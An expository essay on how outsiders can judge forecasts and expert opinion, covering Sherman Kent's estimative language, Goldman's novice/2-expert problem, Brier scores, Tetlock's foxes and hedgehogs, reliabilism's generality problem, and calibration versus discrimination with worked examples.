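# Calibration, process and track records as grounds for trusting forecasts and judgements

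## The problem of trusting a judgement one cannot check

People often need a forecast or an expert opinion most when they cannot check it. A patient acts on a diagnosis, a government on an intelligence estimate, a saver on an interest rate forecast. Considering whether the advice sounds right helps little if they know nothing about the subject. They can also ask how the adviser reached the judgement (the process), or how the adviser's earlier judgements turned out, including the misses (the track record). Philosophers treat this as a problem about expertise and testimony. Psychologists have collected and scored thousands of predictions, looking for calibration among other properties. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

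Suppose a minister must decide whether to move grain stocks before winter, and the decision depends on whether a neighbouring state will close its border by 31 December. One adviser puts the chance at 80% and another at 30%. Both have spent their careers on the region and have written long memos, but the memos rest on readings of the factional politics of a foreign cabinet, and the minister has no way to tell which adviser's reading is right.

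What happens by December will be only weak evidence of which adviser was right. If the border closes, the 80% adviser looks right, but the 30% adviser never said that it would stay open. If she is a good judge, three in ten of the events to which she gives 30% happen, and this may be one of them. If the border stays open, the 80% adviser can make the same defence, since one in five of the events to which he gives 80% should not happen. Still, a minister who began by thinking that one of the two numbers was correct, with no idea which, should be about 73% confident in the 80% figure if the border closes (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3)). Becoming much more confident than that would take many more outcomes.

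### Words in place of numbers

The minister's two advisers at least gave numbers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has been scoring experts' predictions since the 1980s, told a conference in June 2026 that experts tend to use hedges such as "a distinct possibility". According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), a phrase like that can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. It would have been consistent with both advisers' forecasts.

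*Words of Estimative Probability*, by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, describes an early example of this problem. An official estimate of March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates. They had worked on the sentence together and all approved it, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

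Kent's remedy was a table in which "almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12, with lower ranges for less likely events. He ruled out the phrase "a distinct possibility." Some colleagues, whom he calls the poets, thought the table gave language a false precision, and he dropped the idea of printing it in the back of every estimate.

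Official tables now assign ranges of probability to words like "likely", but they help less than one might hope. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by words like "likely" or "very unlikely". They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the range in the official American standard. The average overlap was 32% with the words alone and 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a pop-up that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word, made no substantial difference. The official tables also differ from one another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares scales in which *likely* means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate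 Change and 60–90% for NATO.

Vagueness is also convenient for the speaker. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, so hardly any outcome counts against it. A forecaster who seems to have been wrong can also say that the event nearly happened or is still to come. Tetlock said at the 2026 conference that when high-status forecasters put a number on something, "the best they can do is tie", so people with a reputation have little reason to give up vague language.

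### Goldman's novice and the two experts

A minister who insists on numbers still has two different ones, 80% and 30%, and no way to assess the memos behind them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman's novice has no opinions in the experts' field, or none that she trusts enough to use. Another specialist on the region could check the advisers' claims against what he already knows, but the minister can't. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only a specialist can judge whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can judge it too. Much of an expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that she might still be able to use.

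A novice who can't tell whether two experts' arguments are true can still watch how they debate. If one expert rebuts everything the other puts forward, while her own evidence goes unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably infer that she probably knows more. He is warier of speed and fluency, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness has both, whatever they know. The appearance of expertise is also poor evidence where people can earn money by seeming expert.

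The novice can also count how many other specialists side with the 80% adviser, but their agreement supports him only to the extent that they would be less likely to agree if he were wrong. Suppose that an expert accepts a hypothesis 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Learning that she accepts it should double the novice's odds on it. A second expert of the same quality, who worked independently, doubles them again. Goldman gives the contrasting example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They agree with him just as surely when he is wrong, so once the novice knows the guru's view, even a thousand followers leave the odds unchanged.

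Even a follower who copies the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing, provided that he is no more likely to copy her when she is right than when she is wrong. The novice needs some reason to think that the second expert would have caught the first one's mistake, perhaps because he ran his own experiment or checked her reasoning for errors.

When advisers reach the same judgement independently, their agreement can justify more confidence than any one of them has. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock imagines a CIA director whose five advisers each put 70% on Osama bin Laden being in a certain compound. They haven't talked to each other, and each relies on a different source, such as satellite pictures or human sources. The director should end up above 70%, since each adviser holds evidence that the others lack. In cases like this, the statisticians on Tetlock's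 team raised 70% to roughly 85%, which worked well overall but occasionally went badly wrong. The minister, however, can't easily tell from outside whether people agree because they checked independently or because they followed one another. Goldman allows that scientists may deserve some presumption of independence because they habitually criticise one another, but he doesn't think this lets a novice side with whichever camp is somewhat larger.

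A university or professional body gives credentials to people who have mastered the methods, and accepted the basic claims, that its existing members consider fundamental. A credential therefore shows that the candidate agrees with established experts about the essentials. That is a strong reason to trust the candidate if those experts are competent, but if the whole field is wrong, its credentials will go to people who share its errors. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, where credentials are common but Dawes found real expertise very much in doubt.

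Interests are easier to find out about. If the 80% adviser runs the agency whose budget grows in a border crisis, the minister can discover that without knowing anything about foreign cabinets. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may choose to pay for studies whose results they expect to like, so biased judgement may not explain the whole gap, but a reader still learns something from knowing who paid. Evidence about interests can't show the novice which expert to trust when both have something to gain. It also fails when a whole research community shares a bias, such as a habit of overstating its findings to attract funding, because the colleagues whom the novice would consult share it too.

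A further difficulty is that using these signs well takes some of the knowledge the novice lacks. The novice has to recognise whether a rebuttal answered the point or changed the subject, and whether two economists reached a view independently or learned it from the same teacher.

That leaves the experts' past record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. The obvious objection is that the novice can't tell whether an expert was right in the past without knowing the right answers to past questions in the field, and by definition she doesn't know them. Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. The claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130 is esoteric to an ordinary person in the year 2000, but it will be exoteric to anyone standing in the street there on the day, who can check it by looking.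 If bystanders repeatedly find that someone's claims of this sort are true, they can conclude, without knowing any astronomy, that she has a way of knowing such things that they lack.

A car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can still tell whether it starts after the mechanic has finished. Luck is a weak explanation for a success when there were a great many possible answers, as there were for the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

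Goldman thinks novices can only occasionally check an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often the two expert witnesses have been right before. But a few experts with verified records can vouch for others or train them, which gives novices some reason to trust experts they can't check themselves. This is weaker evidence than a verified record, since not every good practitioner is a good teacher or a strict examiner.

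### Forecasts, base rates and the Brier score

The eclipse forecast is easy to check because the astronomer says flatly that the eclipse will happen. The minister's advisers gave probabilities of 80% and 30%, and what happens at the border will not make either number simply true or false. Checking probabilities requires forecasts stated in a form that can be scored and a rule for scoring them.

A *forecast* states the probability that an event will happen by a set date, where people will clearly be able to see whether it did. An example is "The border will close by 31 December, 80%." "Tensions will remain high" doesn't qualify, because two advisers could still disagree in January about whether they did. A question *resolves* when its outcome is known, and then anyone, including a novice, can score the forecasts on it.

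The usual mark is the *Brier score*, after G. W. Brier, who published it in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and square it. Over $N$ forecasts the score is the average:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability on question $i$ and $o_i$ is the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some studies add the squared gaps for the event happening and for it not happening, which doubles every score and makes the worst 2.) A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a 95% forecast scores about 0.90 if the event doesn't happen.

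If the border closes, the 80% adviser scores 0.04 and the 30% adviser 0.49. If it stays open, they score 0.64 and 0.09. An adviser who had called the closure "a distinct possibility" would have no score. If the border closed, he would be free to say afterwards whether he had meant 80%, which would score 0.04, or 20%, which would score 0.64.

A score means little without something to compare it with, and the simplest comparison is the *base rate*, which is how often events of that kind happen. Suppose that forty disputes like this one have arisen in the region and eight ended in a closed border, a base rate of 20%. If the future resembles the past, a clerk who has read none of the memos and always answers 20% will score 0.64 on the fifth of cases that end in closure and 0.04 on the rest, for an average of 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 someone would score by always saying 50%, even though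 the clerk knows nothing about any particular dispute. An adviser who averages 0.16 on these questions has shown no more skill than the clerk.

Much of what we know about how experts perform on such measures comes from two research programmes that Tetlock led. The first grew out of a 1984 argument about where the Soviet Union was heading. In the EA Global conversation, he recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, but both easily explained them afterwards. He began asking experts for probabilities in advance. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists and found that the specialists were overconfident on the whole.

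The second programme, the Good Judgment Project, tested how accurate people could become if researchers selected, trained and teamed them for accuracy. It entered a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, opened in 2011. Five research programmes competed on questions chosen by the intelligence community, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Brier scores were the official measure, and Tetlock and colleagues report that Good Judgment won. The project's data, millions of forecasts made over four years, have been public since IARPA (2017) announced their release, so outsiders can calculate the scores themselves.

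## What a person believes and how they came to believe it

The *content* of a belief is what someone believes, for example that the border will stay open this year. The *process* is how they formed and revised it, including what evidence they looked for, what they compared the case with, and how much they changed their view when news came in. Two people can reach the same belief in very different ways.

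Suppose one of the minister's advisers looks up the region's 40 earlier disputes and finds that the border stayed open in 32 of them. She checks whether anything makes this dispute unusual, then predicts that the border will stay open. Another adviser consults a horoscope, which has nothing to do with borders and predicts a closure in half of all disputes. This time it happens to predict an open border, so he makes the same forecast as she does. Their forecast could turn out right or wrong.

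| | The belief is right | The belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | She studies the forty disputes and says the border will stay open. It does. | She does the same work, but a coup that nobody foresaw closes the border. |
| **Bad process** | His horoscope predicts an open border, and it stays open. | His horoscope predicts an open border, and it closes. |

A minister who waits to see what happens learns whether an adviser was right, but not whether the adviser relied on research or a horoscope. Suppose research gives the right answer in 80% of disputes and the horoscope in 50%. If the minister initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to use either method, one correct prediction should raise the minister's confidence that the adviser did the research from 50% to only about 62% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5)).

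Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* is the best-known attempt to find out whether experts' accuracy depends more on what they believe or on how they think.

### How Tetlock tested the experts

*Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) describes Tetlock's 284 specialists as people whose professions included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". They were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged about 12 years of experience. Tetlock asked them for forecasts inside and outside their specialities, usually one to five years ahead. The first forecasts date from the mid-1980s and the last data from 2003.

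A typical question offered three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of economic growth, which might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings added up to 10.

This format probably explains why accounts of the study differ on its size. Summaries of Tetlock's own talks give about 28,000 forecasts, while Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361. If every answer consisted of three probabilities, 82,361 probabilities would make about 27,450 answers, so the smaller figure would be a count of answers rather than of single probabilities.

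Tetlock compared the experts' scores with those of educated people forecasting outside their own field, a group of Berkeley undergraduates, and several mechanical rules. The simplest rule, which later became famous as the "chimp", gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. Other rules extended the recent trend in each case, and the most elaborate were statistical models that forecast a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

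### Foxes, hedgehogs and chimps

According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, Tetlock found no significant relation between forecasting accuracy and education, years of experience, academic employment or access to classified information. Better-known experts forecast slightly worse, and specialists did about as well as outsiders who followed the news.

Experts' accuracy also depended little on what they believed about politics. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, as did those who saw world politics in terms of power and those who saw it in terms of ideals. Optimism or pessimism about human potential had a weak effect, and moderates of all kinds did somewhat better than extremists.

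The experts differed most clearly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Tetlock's hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, and are confident in it. His foxes use many ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner say that hedgehogs explaining a forecast were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often said "however".

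The scores below come from the Overcoming Bias summary of the book. Higher is better, and the average expert is at zero.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Trend extrapolation, cautious | 0.035 |
| Trend extrapolation, aggressive | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| "Chimp" (equal odds on every outcome) | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past | −0.025 to −0.045 |

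The gap between foxes and hedgehogs is 0.04, and the gap between foxes and the statistical models is 0.055. So a government that had listened to a hedgehog would have gained something by switching to a fox, and more by a further switch from the fox to a model. Tetlock also measured how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts explained. The models averaged 47%, while the best people struggled to get past 20% and the worst hedgehogs were below 7%.

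Experts beat some simple rules, those that just repeated the base rates of the recent past. They also did no worse than chimps, though people have been claiming otherwise for twenty years. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes Louis Menand's review of the book, in which he concluded that people who study the world for a living forecast worse than "dart-throwing monkeys". Mother Jones (2009) repeated the claim that pundits choosing among three answers were right less than a third of the time.

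The average expert in Tetlock's book scored slightly better than the dart-tossing chimp, though hedgehogs scored worse, and Tschoegl and Armstrong report that forecasters frequently did worse than equal odds. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimps. It did show that specialists struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and also struggled to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

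The experts were also much too sure of themselves. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident, their predictions came true about 70% of the time. He also recalled that Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, had cited his book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. This was a strange use of the findings, because the study gave no reason to think that people who know less would forecast better. The Berkeley undergraduates in the study did far worse than the experts, and worse than random guessing.

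### Getting it right and thinking the right way

Tetlock judged the experts by two standards. *Getting it right* means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. *Thinking the right way* means having beliefs that fit together logically and changing them by the right amount when evidence comes in. An observer can often check whether people think the right way long before the outcome is known.

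Someone who believes that nuclear war has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, independent of other years, should put the chance of at least one war in a century at 63.4%, because the chance of avoiding war for a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that people take instead: some add the hundred chances and get 100%, and others average them and get 1%. Both answers contradict the person's own assumptions, so we can tell they are mistaken without waiting a century or knowing the true risk.

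The test of changing one's mind is similar. Imagine an expert who is 70% confident in his theory of the neighbouring government. He says that if the theory is right there is a 10% chance that the border will close, and that if his rivals are right the chance is 60%. Then the border closes. By his own numbers, his confidence in the theory should fall to 28%:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.28$$

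Tetlock calls a statement like this a reputational bet, and he checked whether experts honoured theirs. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, when events went against them, foxes moved 59% of the way they should have and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, a typical fox would go from 70% to about 45%, and a typical hedgehog only to 62%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

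When events went their way, however, hedgehogs moved their beliefs 80% of the prescribed distance and foxes 60%. Foxes therefore adjusted too little in both directions, by about the same degree, while hedgehogs learned four times as much from their successes as from their failures. Someone who keeps learning more from success than from failure will grow more confident over a career even if his theory is no good.

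LeCompte lists seven excuses that experts gave for their misses:

- The test of the forecast was unfair.
- An unlikely shock from outside had upset things.
- The event had almost happened.
- It would still happen, only later.
- Nobody can predict politics anyway.
- It was the right mistake to make, given what was at stake.
- They had been unlucky.

In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a talk given during the Iraq War, Tetlock (2007) described experts on that war using several of the same excuses.

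Any of these excuses can be true, since unlikely things do happen and some wars were close to breaking out. But they are suspicious because people used them selectively. Experts often said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but according to Collins almost none of them made the same allowance for other people's. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, which helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. He could close the gap between the two groups only with implausibly large adjustments.

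The hedgehogs have better defences than these. Tetlock agrees that they sometimes foresee what nobody else does, and credits them with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, but they also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. Someone who fears surprises more than false alarms might reasonably accept that trade-off. The economist John Cochrane has suggested that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasting, which means predicting what will happen *if* a government adopts some policy. Gardner and Tetlock doubted this in their reply, *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), but admitted that it is very hard to test, because a forecaster can always say that the government never adopted quite the right policy.

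Hedgehogs are also more useful in a group, because they exaggerate in different directions. The average of their forecasts beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. Tschoegl, who used to forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that fund managers behaved roughly as if they consulted four foxes, an optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic one. This gave them an average forecast and a sense of how far off it might be.

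### The argument for trusting the process

Tetlock summed up his study in the 2007 talk by saying, "How you think matters more than what you think." As advice for someone like the minister, this needs an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The next question will be a new one, but the person will probably go about it in much the same way as before.
2. Some ways of going about questions lead to the truth more often than others.
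3. An outsider can find out which way a person uses without already knowing whether the new belief is true.
4. So an outsider who can't check the new belief should decide how far to trust it mainly by how the person reached it.

The idea is older than Tetlock's research. In *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a person who concludes that a toadstool is poisonous whenever he sees that it is yellow. Ramsey thought we should judge this habit by how often yellow toadstools really are poisonous, and that the person's confidence should match that proportion. If 70% of yellow toadstools are poisonous, he should be 70% confident that a given one is. This is close to what psychologists now mean by good calibration. In a short note on knowledge from 1929, Ramsey added that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable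 process.

Goldman turned this into a general theory of justification in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Sight in good light and clear memory qualify, but wishful thinking, guesswork and the adviser's horoscope don't, even when the belief they produce happens to be true.

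But reliabilism supports only part of the argument. In Goldman's theory, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that the process behind it is reliable. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing it is there, even though she knows nothing about optics. The minister has to *recognise* a reliable process in somebody else, which is harder, and philosophy alone can't show that people can do it.

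*Expert Political Judgment* offers some evidence that they can. Tetlock measured thinking styles with questions that did not depend on how the forecasts turned out. The style also seems to persist, since LeCompte reports that people who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their field. Some beliefs persist too. A Marxist in 1988 was probably still a Marxist in 1992 and applied the same theory to the next question. If one ideology had been much closer to the truth than the rest, the minister could have done well by picking advisers who believed in it, but Tetlock looked for such an ideology and didn't find one.

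The evidence has two weaknesses. It is a correlation, so foxes may forecast better for some reason other than their style of thinking. Also, according to Overcoming Bias, Tetlock found the distinction in the data after trying many other possible explanations of accuracy. A pattern found by searching through many variables needs fresh tests, and later research on thinking styles has provided some.

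### Which process?

A philosophical difficulty remains even if the data are perfect. Reliability is how often a process gets things right, so it belongs to a *type* of process that people can use many times. But the process behind any particular belief belongs to countless types at once. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), with the example of a man named Smith who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one nearby. Smith has used his eyesight, identified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and formed a visual belief through a window. Each of these types has its own success rate, and reliabilism gives no rule for choosing which one determines whether his belief is justified.

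The narrowest possible type, such as "looking at this tree, from this window, at this moment", is no use because it has only one member. It is 100% reliable if Smith is right and 0% reliable if he is wrong, so asking whether the process is reliable is the same as asking whether the belief is true. A very broad type, such as "thinking about politics", is no use either, because it covers every expert in Tetlock's study and doesn't distinguish between them.

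The minister would face the same problem with a real fox. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs on the whole, but Tetlock found a task on which they did badly. While Quebec was debating independence, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. When he divided the question into detailed scenarios about elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes, who could imagine every scenario and found each one fairly plausible. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their accuracy had dropped to the hedgehogs' level. The minister would have to decide whether to treat a fox who builds elaborate scenarios as "a fox forecasting", which is comparatively reliable, or as "a fox working through scenarios", which isn't.

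One answer is to use the more specific type because it makes a difference to accuracy. The philosopher James Beebe proposed something like this in 2004. He would take beliefs that come from the same kind of mental procedure, keep dividing them by whatever affects their chance of being true, and stop when no further division affects it. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected in 2013 that one can nearly always find another division that affects it, until the beliefs in each type are either all true or all false, as with the type that contains only Smith's single glance at the tree.

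This seems a serious problem for reliabilism as a theory of justification. It is less serious for the minister, who will run out of scored forecasts long before reaching a type with one member. A sensible minister would use the most specific type that still has a decent amount of evidence. But there will often be more than one such type, and they will suggest different degrees of trust. Knowing that an adviser is a fox is a reason to trust her more than an otherwise similar hedgehog, but it isn't enough to conclude that her forecasts are right, say, 74% of the time.

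### When the content is evidence too

Logic students learn that rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake, called the genetic fallacy. A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dreamed of a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though dreaming is a very unreliable way to do chemistry.

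The argument for trusting the process is only that a belief from a bad process is less *likely* to be true, as far as someone who can't check it can tell. The charge would be fair if the argument were that a bad process makes a belief false. Chemists could check Kekulé's idea by experiment, and once they had, the dream no longer mattered. A process also includes how people revise a belief. By the time chemists accepted the ring, it had survived a great deal of testing, so the process behind their belief was much better than the one that gave Kekulé the idea.

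A more troublesome objection is that the content of a belief can reveal a bad process. If an adviser says that the neighbouring state will close its border because its leaders are lizards, the minister can tell that his reasoning is bad without asking about his methods. Less extreme cases are common in forecasting. Gardner and Tetlock mention people who think a mass drowning caused by a dam collapse in California is more likely than a mass drowning in California from any cause. That is impossible, because the second category includes the first, and anyone can spot the error from the two probabilities alone.

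Even the difference between foxes and hedgehogs is partly a difference in what they predict. LeCompte attributes the hedgehogs' poor scores to their habit of predicting too much change. Foxes more often predicted little or no change, which is usually what happened. A minister who didn't know the distinction could have improved on many hedgehogs' forecasts just by discounting predictions of upheaval.

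So the argument's conclusion is too strong if it means that outsiders should ignore the content of a prediction. The argument works best in a case like the two advisers on the border, where both predictions are sensible and the minister has no independent reason to prefer either.

### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admires *Expert Political Judgment* but thinks it is unfair to experts. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It, first posted in 2005), he points out that Tetlock avoided questions that would strike the experts as dumb, which excluded those on which they already agree. For example, an economist asked whether printing enormous amounts of money will cause inflation would have answered correctly and with great confidence. On Caplan's reading, the study shows that experts are overconfident about the controversial questions in their field, but it doesn't show that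 they are overconfident about its core findings.

Caplan adds, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It), that the questions were too *easy* for the chimp. Someone who knew the subject had already divided the possible answers into three reasonable ranges. The chimp could not predict that the economy would grow by a million per cent, and it was using some of the question-writer's knowledge when it gave each range a one-third chance.

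This seems right about the chimp, and it explains how Berkeley undergraduates could lose to one. It also limits what the study can show about credentials. Nearly everyone in it was a highly educated professional, so when Tetlock found that education made no difference, he was comparing people who had a lot of it with people who had slightly more. The undergraduates were the only group without that training, and they did terribly. Similarly, the finding that content doesn't matter applies only to views that such professionals hold on questions they still argue about. An adviser's beliefs on settled questions, such as whether germs cause disease, could still matter.

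Tetlock has accepted part of this. He told EA Global that people are wrong to believe he thinks experts are useless. But he doesn't think that easier questions would always make a fairer test. Tetlock and colleagues (2024) argue that a good question falls between the impossible, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years, and the trivial. Their example of a trivial question is whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build nuclear weapons. Experts would do well on such questions, but so would anyone who reads a newspaper.

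Their paper then scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead, on subjects that change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. They admit that the samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude. Still, the result suggests that the value of expertise depends on the subject, contrary to both Gove's version of the findings and a blanket defence of experts.

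Caplan's objection is less of a problem for the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, because both groups answered the same sort of questions. LeCompte reports that adjusting for difficulty raised both groups' scores, but the hedgehogs still scored lower. However, no adjustment can account for questions that Tetlock never asked, and on questions with a well-established answer, a confident person with one good theory may do better than a fox who keeps adding qualifications. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) thinks that nobody should have expected more from the experts. He sees expertise as unusual knowledge of the facts about a subject, and thinks that nothing in an expert's training provides a reliable way to turn those facts into predictions.

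## Calibration and discrimination

Tetlock's experts were overconfident and had trouble telling which events would happen. Overconfidence is a failure of *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The second problem is a failure of *discrimination*, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other. The difference matters to the minister because an outsider with an adviser's record can correct poor calibration but not poor discrimination.

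### Drawing a calibration curve

Researchers measure calibration by grouping many forecasts and comparing each group with what happened, because a single forecast of 70% can't be well or badly calibrated. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this. Before each hand, a bridge player states the probability that she will win. The researcher sorts her forecasts into ten groups (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), works out how often she won in each group, and plots that frequency against the group's midpoint. If she is well calibrated, the points lie close to a 45-degree line.

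Suppose she gave herself a chance between 70% and 80% on forty hands and won 24 of them. The point for that group is at 75% across and 60% up, 15 percentage points below the diagonal. An overconfident player's points usually lie below the diagonal on the right, where she expects to win, and above it on the left, where she expects to lose, so her curve is flatter than the diagonal. A group with only a few forecasts can also miss the diagonal by luck.

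The same method works for a website, or for an AI system that rates its own answers. FiveThirtyEight, an American site that forecast elections and sports, published calibration curves for its forecasts. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) reproduces the curves from June 2019. By then the site had given about 108,000 outcomes a 10% chance, and 9% of them had happened.

### Three weather forecasters

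A curve that follows the diagonal doesn't prove that the forecaster knows much. Imagine three people forecasting rain in a town where it rains on 30 of 100 days. Anna knows only how often it rains, so she says 30% every day. Ben says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of them. Carl sorts the days as Ben does but is more confident, so he says 100% when Ben says 90% and 0% when Ben says 15%.

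Anna is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the days when she said 30%. Ben is too, since it rained on 18 of the 20 days when he said 90% and on 12 of the 80 days when he said 15%. Carl is badly calibrated, because it rained on 12 of the days when he had ruled rain out. But his Brier score of 0.14 is much better than Anna's 0.21, though worse than Ben's 0.12.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that explains this. He split the Brier score into three parts:

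$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Each sum runs over the different probabilities the forecaster used. Here $p_k$ is one of those probabilities, $n_k$ is the number of days on which she stated it, and $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of those days on which it rained. $N$ is the total number of days, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all days on which it rained.

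Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often it rained when she gave it. On a calibration curve, the gap is the vertical distance from the diagonal. Discrimination measures how far the frequency of rain in each group differs from the overall frequency. It has a minus sign because greater discrimination lowers the score, and lower scores are better. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is 0 where it always or never rains and reaches its maximum of 0.25 where it rains half the time.

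| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Carl | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Carl's forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on 20% of the days and by 15 on the rest, so his miscalibration is 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.02. Ben and Carl sort the days in the same way, so they have the same discrimination, 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)² = 0.09.

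The formula follows from looking separately at each group of days that received the same forecast. The average squared gap in a group is $(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 + \bar{o}_k(1-\bar{o}_k)$. The forecaster could have avoided the first term by choosing a better number. The second is the scatter that remains because the group contains both wet and dry days. In Ben's two groups the scatter is 0.09 and 0.1275, which averages 0.12 over the hundred days and makes up his whole score. The scatter for all hundred days as a single group is 0.21. Ben's sorting removed 0.09 of it, which is his discrimination.

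Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply Murphy's split to groups of AI agents to look for differences that a total score could hide. The split also shows why comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can mislead. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who always says 2% will score about 0.02, which is far better than Ben's score but takes no more knowledge than Anna has.

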